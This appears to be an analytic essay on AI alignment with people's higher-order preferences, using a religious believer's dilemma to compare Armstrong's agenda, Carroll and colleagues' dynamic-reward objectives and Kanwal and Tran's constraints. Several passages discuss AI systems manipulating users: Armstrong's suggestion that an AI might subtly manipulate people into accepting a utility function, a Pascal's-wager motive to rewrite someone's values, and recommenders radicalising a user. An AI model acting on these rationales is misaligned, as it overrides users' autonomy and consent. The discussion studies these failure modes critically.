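How the system treats the believer's wish to keep her faith therefore depends on whether the wish is final or instrumental. If she wants to keep her faith only because she expects her deity to reward her for it, and the deity does not exist, the system drops the wish and keeps the underlying preference, such as a desire for safety. If she wants to believe for its own sake, the wish keeps its weight. The system could find out which is true by asking whether she would want to go on believing if her deity did not exist. But she may never have considered this, and the agenda gives less weight to answers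 about situations so far from a person's experience, even though the outcome here depends on her answer.

Critics doubted that a system could extend partial preferences in this way. For example, someone may value conscious experience without knowing how to tell which physical systems are conscious. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do this, but thought the difficulty was in connecting the symbols in people's heads to the world. Another critic thought the plan had too many hand-designed parts, and that large models with plenty of computing power might make some of them unnecessary. This critic especially distrusted the higher levels, because people often describe how to reason in ways that would be disastrous if a machine followed them.

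People might also reject the result. The agenda constructs a utility function instead of discovering one, so no fact can prove a person wrong when they say "that isn't what I want". Armstrong considers letting people take part in the construction, which seems sensible. He also suggests that if the function is safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. One reader asked why the person shouldn't be allowed to change it. In the believer's case, the AI would decide how much her faith matters to her and then manipulate her until she agreed. A preference about how one's preferences change would rule this out, if the AI gave it enough weight.

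### Manipulation as regret

Before designers can build an assistant that avoids manipulating people, they need to say what manipulation is. Armstrong shows why this is hard with an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another button until the outsider flips it back. The same behavior fits three interpretations. If the agent values pressing the first button, the switch overrides what it wants, like coercive brain surgery. If it values pressing the second, the switch frees it from a constraint similar to an annoying social obligation. Or the switch may change which button the agent enjoys pressing, in which case it is rational throughout.

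One commenter replied that the example leaves out too much, because it matters whether the switch damages the agent. With a person, we could look for signs of injury, such as more mistakes in everything else they do. This test might detect brain surgery, but a skilful argument could change someone's religion without impairing them.

Armstrong and Mindermann adopt the first reading in an appendix. An outside agent can leave a person alone or replace their policy with one that maximises some other reward, and the pair (p, R) stays the same in both cases. The planner, p, already specifies what the person will do after an override, since a policy covers every situation, including those in which someone has tampered with the person. R still contains what they valued before. The override creates a gap between what the person now does and what would be good according to R.

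They measure this gap by regret:

regret of an action = value under R of the agent's best action − value under R of this action

An action overrides the person's reward function if its regret is high. Suppose R again gives the believer 10 for keeping her faith and 2 for learning the truth. Suppose also that the book could not in fact shake her, but that she flinches from it anyway. An assistant has these options:

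| What the assistant does | What happens | Value under R | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves her alone | she keeps her faith and does not read | 10 | 2 |
| rewires her to plan perfectly | she reads and keeps her faith | 12 | 0 |
| makes her want to doubt | she reads and loses her faith | 2 | 10 |

The definition correctly counts the last option as an override. But it doesn't count rewiring her brain as one, and it does count leaving her alone as one to some degree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that there is no natural default, so failing to make someone perfectly rational can also count as an override. They admit that their formalism does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". A modeller could add these to R as things the person values, but would then need to know how much the person values them.

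An assistant that maximised its best estimate of her reward would have a motive to tamper with her even if she were already rational. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.01 chance that whatever she wants after an override is what she truly wants. It could make her love wallpaper, which is easy to provide. If this would be worth 100 by her new values and 11.95 by her old ones, the expected value of changing her is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 11.95, or about 12.83. Leaving her alone is worth only 12, since a rational believer would read the book and keep her faith. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager.

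The definition also depends on having the right R. Behaviour can't rule out that she had always valued faith while she believed and doubt once she didn't, in which case the last option in the table would involve no regret.

### Choosing which self to serve

Carroll and colleagues use a dynamic-reward model, in which a person has a different reward function for each cognitive state instead of a single R. They compare eight objectives an AI system could have when these functions conflict.

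In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob rates seeing them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at 100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to normal. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 and there are three steps.

| Objective | Conspiracies at every step | Doing nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
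| Real-time reward: judge each step by what Bob wants then | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | conspiracies |
| Initial reward: judge every step by what he wanted at the start | −300 | 0 | nothing |
| ParetoUD: do only what every possible Bob likes at least as much as nothing | −300 for the original Bob, so not allowed | 0 | nothing |

Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to the real-time objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. If the system planned over only two steps, Bob's initial dislike would cancel out his later enjoyment, and the system would have no incentive to influence him. Shorter planning can remove some bad incentives but create others, because a system that plans only one step ahead will use clickbait that loses the user's trust later.

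Judging by initial rewards seems safer here only because Bob starts out sensible. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him that way, and if he recovered, it would draw him back in. The objective also does not always protect the desires it serves. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. The system encourages him. When he becomes a poet and hates it, the system keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved.

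ParetoUD has the opposite fault. It protects every version of the person, so when they disagree strongly it may allow nothing except inaction. (Among the policies it allows, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off.)

An assistant with the real-time objective would argue the believer out of her faith if it expected her to be easier to please as a sceptic, and to stay one for long enough. With the initial objective, it would protect her faith and try to restore it if she lost it, even if by then she was glad to be free of it. With ParetoUD, it would leave her faith alone unless she and the sceptic she might become agreed on something, such as enjoying a good history of her church.

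Carroll and colleagues point out that the same influence can seem welcome if the story changes but the numbers stay the same. If the system were a therapist and Bob's initial state were a harmful way of thinking that he defended, we might want the therapist to change him. We therefore can't tell from the numbers alone whether the influence is unwanted or helpful.

Bob's view of being changed might distinguish them, but in this model he can express it only indirectly, through his ratings of the system's actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate the change from one reward function to another. Suppose Bob gives −250 to becoming a conspiracy theorist. Over three steps, showing him conspiracies is now worth 100 − 250 = −150 in real-time reward, so the system does not influence him. Over five steps, it is worth −100 − 250 + 400 = 50, so the system does. If his objection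 is only one term in the total, a long enough period of enjoyment will outweigh it.

### Second-order preferences as limits

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, avoid this by making meta-preferences into constraints. An assistant tries to increase its estimate of the person's well-being, but may use only policies that stay within certain limits on how it changes them. No amount of well-being can buy an exception. They describe five limits:

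- Inner coherence: the assistant should not create too much conflict between the person's momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, the person should not be too dissatisfied with how it went.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences should not move too far from where they would have been under some baseline, such as no assistant or a human tutor.
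- Epistemic integrity: factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences should not be expected to grow.
- Empowerment: the less certain the assistant is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The limit of epistemic integrity applies most directly to the believer. One way to measure her error is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability she gives a claim and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). If her deity does not exist and she gives its existence a probability of 0.9, her error is 0.81. An assistant that raised her probability to 0.95 would increase the error to about 0.9, so it must not strengthen her faith, even if she asks it to. It may help reduce her error but does not have to. Kanwal and Tran advise caution where reliable evidence is limited, and an assistant may well decide that this covers the existence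 of a deity, in which case the limit does not settle what it should do.

Reflective endorsement evaluates the whole period by the preferences the person has at the end, which the assistant has helped to shape. A believer who lost her faith might be pleased about it afterwards, as the converted Bob was pleased with his conspiracies. Bounded influence is meant to prevent an assistant from winning approval this way. It caps the distance from the baseline at each step and the sum of these distances over time.

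Kanwal and Tran intend the cap at each step to limit the speed of change, but in their formulas it limits how far the person is from the baseline, not how far they moved since the previous step. Suppose the believer's wish to keep her faith would stay at 0.9 without the assistant, and the cap is 0.3. The cap would allow the assistant to lower that wish to 0.6 in a single month or over three.

The sum discourages sudden changes. Going down by 0.1 a month for three months uses 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6 of the allowance, while dropping the full 0.3 in the first month uses 0.9. But the sum counts a change again every month it lasts, so a single, permanent shift of 0.1 would use up an allowance of 0.6 in six months. Over a long enough period, the assistant therefore couldn't have any lasting effect on what she wants, even one she had asked for.

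Empowerment is a more practical guide. If the assistant can't tell whether she cares more about her faith or the truth, it should consider which choice is easier to undo. She can read the book next year if she leaves it unread now, but she may not be able to recover her faith once she has lost it. This favours waiting, as long as the assistant doesn't hide the book.

These are meta-preferences in an unusual sense, because they come from the designers and apply to everyone. The believer may not share them. She may have a second-order preference of her own for help to believe more firmly, whatever the evidence, but epistemic integrity overrides it. Kanwal and Tran say that their five limits are one possible set and reflect normative choices. They leave open how to measure conflict or influence, how strict the limits should be, and which baseline to use. They also concede that a baseline of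 no intervention is a poor guide when a person's existing path involves addiction or discrimination. They give no rule for cases where no policy meets all the limits.

### What people would ideally want

These proposals are mostly theoretical, but researchers have tested a simple version of the idea on people. Khambatta and colleagues (2023) built recommendation systems that based suggestions on either a person's actual preferences or the preferences they would ideally have. In an experiment with 6,488 participants, recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people who received them were more likely to feel better off and to think their time was well spent. They were also willing to pay more for the service and more inclined to use it again.

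This is good evidence that clicks can be a poor measure of what people want, and that asking about their ideals can help. It is weaker evidence that ideals should take priority over desires whenever the two conflict. Choosing something to read or watch carries little risk, and people may report more satisfaction with a choice that flatters them. The believer's problem is also different because her ideals may conflict with each other. She might want to be someone who faces the truth and also someone whose faith never fails.

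Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says it can be acceptable for people to rely on Claude for tasks such as coding, but that it matters whether they would endorse this reliance on reflection. It gives no formula for weighing one level of desire against another, so Claude has to judge case by case.

Suppose the believer asks an assistant every evening to reassure her that her deity exists. Under this guidance, the assistant should consider whether she would be glad, on reflection, to depend on it for this. It could ask her, and she might decide that she doesn't want a faith that needs nightly reassurance. But if reflection includes reading the sceptical book, she can't find out what she would endorse without taking the risk she wants to avoid.
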